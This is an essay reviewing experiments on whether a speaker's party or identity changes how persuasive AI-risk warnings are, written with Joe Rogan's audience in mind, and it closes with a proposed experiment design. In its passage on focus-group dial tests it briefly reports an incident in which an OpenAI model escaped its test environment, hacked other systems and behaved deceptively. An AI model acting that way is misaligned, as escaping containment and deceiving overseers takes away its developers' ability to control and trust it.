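In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope took advantage of Trump's habit of taking both liberal and conservative positions on the same issue. They told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy, such as a higher minimum wage, and told others that he took the conservative side. A third group heard nothing about his views. The people most likely to adopt his position, whether it was liberal or conservative, were strong Republicans, those who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and those who knew little about politics.

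Republicans like these also make up much of Rogan's news audience. But Barber and Pope didn't ask about AI, and Trump's positions on AI have been harder to follow than a one-sentence position on the minimum wage.

*Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) came closer to the experience of a podcast because its participants listened to the message. The study ran around the 2020 election with more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats. The researchers took two excerpts from an address by Barack Obama and two from an address by Donald Trump, in each case one sympathetic to immigrants and one about stopping illegal immigration. Some participants heard a recording of the president himself, others heard a voice actor read the same words, introduced only as part of a presidential speech, and a control group heard nothing.

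Hearing a president give a speech moved people's beliefs by roughly 2% to 8% in the direction of the speech. In nearly every case, an actor's version of the speech produced most of that movement. The president's identity made an important difference only when he said something his own party didn't expect, as when Republicans heard Trump welcome immigrants. His identity then accounted for 44% to 60% of the total effect.

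The researchers also played some people a president's speech pardoning a Thanksgiving turkey, to check whether a familiar voice was enough to change opinions on immigration. Hearing the speech did not change those opinions.

Afrouzi and colleagues found no comparable effect for the other party's president. Republicans who knew they were hearing Obama weren't clearly harder to persuade than Republicans who heard the actor. This counts against the idea that a Democratic senator's name would make an AI warning less persuasive to Republican listeners, though the topic here was immigration and Obama is only one Democrat.

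The researchers use a formula to explain when a name should matter. When a listener learns who gave a message, their belief in it changes by

(1 − *p*) × (*b* − *a*)

Here *p* is the probability the listener had already given to this person being the speaker. Their belief in the claim is *b* if this person makes it and *a* if someone else does. The first bracket measures surprise, and the second measures how much more the listener trusts this speaker than the alternatives.

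Suppose a Republican hears an anonymous warning that AI could kill millions of people. She would consider it 60% likely to be true if it came from Trump and 40% likely if it came from anyone else. If she had thought there was only a 5% chance that the speaker was Trump, learning that it was him would raise her belief by

(1 − 0.05) × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.19

or 19 percentage points. If she had been 80% sure it was Trump, the increase would be only 4 points. Since Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, a serious warning from him now should have an unusually large effect on his supporters.

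The formula also shows how an experiment can miss the effect of a speaker's party. If a listener guesses from the wording that an unnamed speaker is a Democrat, he may discount the warning immediately. Confirming his guess then changes his response little, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that he doesn't care about party.

### When people recognize the words

People may have made this kind of guess in an experiment on censorship by Matthew Hall, Tyler Leigh and Brittany Solomon, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Trump’s anti-free speech rhetoric increases support for censorship among his voters* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, which used statements that Trump and two of his officials made after Charlie Kirk's assassination. The 1,305 participants included 653 Trump voters. One group read adapted quotations in favor of restricting speech,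 another read versions with the meaning reversed, and a third read nothing. Half of the people who read quotations saw them attributed to the real speakers by name, and the other half saw them attributed to a prominent politician.

Trump voters who read the quotations against free speech became more willing to let the government censor media that attacked Republicans, while other voters became less willing to allow censorship of media that attacked their own side. Adding the names made no difference in either group. Hall thought Republicans either already knew the statements or recognized the tone.

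This seems to conflict with the immigration experiment, in which Trump's name mattered most when he departed from his party's usual position. But the censorship statements were already in the news, so a reader might have guessed the source. The name would then add little under Afrouzi's formula. Or Trump voters may simply have found the arguments convincing.

The study is relevant to the idea that Rogan's listeners distrust AI rules because they fear censorship, though it wasn't about AI. Some Trump voters evidently accept censorship when it would restrain their opponents. A listener who calls an AI agency a censor may object mainly to the people he expects to run it. Dolan notes that nobody knows how long the change in opinion lasted.

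### Blaming each party for misusing AI

For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2025), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke recruited about 1,500 Republicans, 1,500 Democrats and 1,500 independents in June 2024. Some read that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive voters, some read the same about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing.

People objected to the deception, including when their own side was responsible, but their opinion of the party didn't change, and neither party lost support, even among its opponents. A Republican who already dislikes Democrats may have little room to dislike them more.

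The story had a larger effect on what people wanted done about AI. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which didn't single out a party, 38% of people who had read about deceptive campaigns wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI systems, compared with 29% of the control group. When the researchers later named the deceptive party, support for a halt rose significantly among Democrats, whichever party it was.

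That result suggests that people respond to the danger. If Democrats had judged the story along party lines, they should have been less alarmed by their own party's deception. In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a halt, so wanting to stop AI wasn't a left-wing position at the time.

However, the villains were candidates, not the companies or officials that Rogan's guests usually blame. Jungherr and colleagues also used short written descriptions, which they thought might understate the effect of vivid or repeated stories.

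### Which AI warnings people find convincing

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested three invented political statements on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). One promised new jobs and higher productivity from AI and automation, another predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and the third combined the two. The researchers attributed none of the statements to a real politician.

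The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People who began with favorable views of the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who began with unfavorable views responded more to the optimistic one, so the statements brought people's views closer together. If political loyalties alone had determined their responses, people should have most resisted statements that contradicted their existing views. But the researchers left out the party names that might have produced that resistance.

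The statements changed opinions more easily than they produced action, and none of them made people more willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, nearly 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did so on the petition website. Listeners who applaud a guest for wanting AI regulated may be similarly unlikely to act.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared messages about different dangers of AI, looking for ones that would mobilize the public. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about human extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups.

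Extinction's low ranking fits the prediction that the size of a danger isn't what matters most to people. The ranking seems to have little to do with party, since the theme did badly almost everywhere. Messages about weapons of mass destruction divided people more by politics, appealing mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. This may be why the Harris brothers' warning about Chinese spies would suit a conservative audience better than a general warning about superintelligence.

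Ranking messages doesn't show whether they change minds, because someone who finds all four convincing still has to put one last. A few sentences may also be too little to make extinction seem plausible. The audience's median estimate of the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. There was no control group, and people who go to such a talk are probably more receptive than most. Still, the event was closer than a slogan to the long conversations that Rogan's listeners hear.

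The test that comes closest to the question of messengers also has no control group. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that AI might be catastrophic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

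In August, the firm gave participants an account of a real incident instead of the three executives. In the incident, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now took the future danger more seriously.

If conservatives had judged the warning by its messengers' politics, Musk's name should have helped, since he had campaigned for Trump. His name may not have offset Altman's and Amodei's, or conservatives may have distrusted anyone who profits from AI. Rogan also considered financial interest when he doubted people who told him AI was safe. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds too, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Either change could have helped, and so could a different mix of people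 in the August groups.

In the first round of focus groups, participants supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as having the Department of Energy test AI systems, than to "more regulation" in general. A guest on Rogan's show might therefore meet less resistance by explaining exactly what an inspector would do than by just calling for more government oversight.

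### How long the effects last

A speaker's party can affect how listeners feel about that party without changing their views on the issue. In September 2025, 1,983 Republicans and Democrats discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot in an experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers separately varied which party the chatbot claimed to represent and whether it agreed with the participant.

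People who agreed with a chatbot from the other party felt warmer toward that party afterward. The gap between their feelings toward the two parties shrank by about 11% of its original size, compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. No combination of party and opinion substantially changed what people thought about the issue. When Kim and colleagues surveyed them again at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared.

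By analogy, a Republican who fears AI and hears a Democratic senator express the same fear might think slightly better of Democrats for a few weeks without becoming more or less afraid. But the participants had chosen issues that mattered to them and probably had firm views on them. Few voters treat AI as a priority, so their opinions of it may be easier to change.

Other source cues can have no effect, even at first. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that people found policy arguments just as persuasive when they knew AI had written them. The arguments cited human experts, though, and readers may have cared more about those experts than about the author. Repeated messages can also fail to persuade. In a field experiment described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), two months of covert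 persuasion barely changed people's opinions.

These results don't rule out stronger effects from Rogan, whom many listeners have known for years. Party cues about AI may also have become stronger since some of the experiments took place. *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws, and describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan. It suggests that disagreement over how to define the problem and which policy tools to use could trigger a partisan split. People who answered Jungherr's questions in 2024 had heard much less of that disagreement than listeners have now.

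Wang (2026) registered a newer trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which was due to finish in November 2026 but has no published results. Some participants first reflect on an economic group they belong to, and others on a cultural group. All participants then divide $100 among organizations that deal with different effects of AI. The trial could show whether people think about AI differently as workers than as members of a culture, but it doesn't vary who delivers a warning.

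### An experiment with Rogan's listeners

A decisive experiment would use short audio clips in the style of a podcast interview. One actor would read every warning, so that nobody's voice or charm affected the result, and the introduction would say whose words they were. The senators and the engineer would be fictional, to avoid old feelings about real people, and the researcher would tell participants so afterward. Each listener would hear one randomly chosen combination:

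| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Speaker | A Democratic senator, a Republican senator, an engineer who quit an AI company, or nobody named |
| Blame | An AI company, federal officials, or nobody |
| Danger | A leak of private chatbot conversations, or an AI that could kill billions of people |
| Remedy | None, or mandatory federal testing before release |

That makes 48 combinations. The researcher wouldn't need a large group for each one, because everyone who heard the Republican senator would help measure his effect, whatever else was in the clip.

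About a week before the clip, participants would report their party, their opinion of Trump, their trust in companies and government, and how often they listened to Rogan. After the clip, they would say how dangerous AI is, whether they support mandatory testing, and whether the speaker seemed honest and well informed. They could also send a real message to their member of Congress, since so few people in Battiston's study followed through on a petition. The researcher would repeat the questions a month later.

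The main calculation would compare how the two parties' listeners reacted to the two senators. Suppose 60% of Republican listeners supported testing after hearing the Republican and 48% after hearing the Democrat, while the figures for Democratic listeners were 66% and 74%. The effect of political side would be

(60 − 48) − (66 − 74) = 20 percentage points

The researcher would then do the same calculation for the share who called AI very dangerous. A result near zero would support the weak version of the claim, and a large result would support the strong version. If both senators did worse than the unnamed speaker among listeners of every party, general distrust of politicians would be the better explanation.

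Comparing the clips that blame a company with those that blame officials would show whether listeners more readily blame one than the other, and whether that depends on their party. Comparing clips with and without the call for federal testing would show whether proposing that remedy makes listeners doubt the danger.

Rogan's own influence would need a separate test. The researcher could play everyone a real excerpt from the Yampolskiy episode, with Rogan's agreement cut from half of the copies. Any difference in belief between the two groups would then come from Rogan's reaction, because both would hear the same words from Yampolskiy.

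The roughly 2,500 listeners needed to detect a 10-point effect of political side would all have to hear one of the senators. If each senator got a third of the participants, and the engineer and the unnamed speaker got a sixth each, the total would be

2,500 ÷ (2/3) = 3,750 listeners

If a tenth of adults listen to the show, an ordinary survey would have to contact at least 37,500 people to find that many listeners. A company that already tracks what its panel members watch and play could find them more cheaply. The researcher should also recruit a similar number of people who don't listen to Rogan but match his listeners in age, sex and party. Without them, even a clear result might apply to young, mostly Republican men in general, not just to Rogan's listeners.
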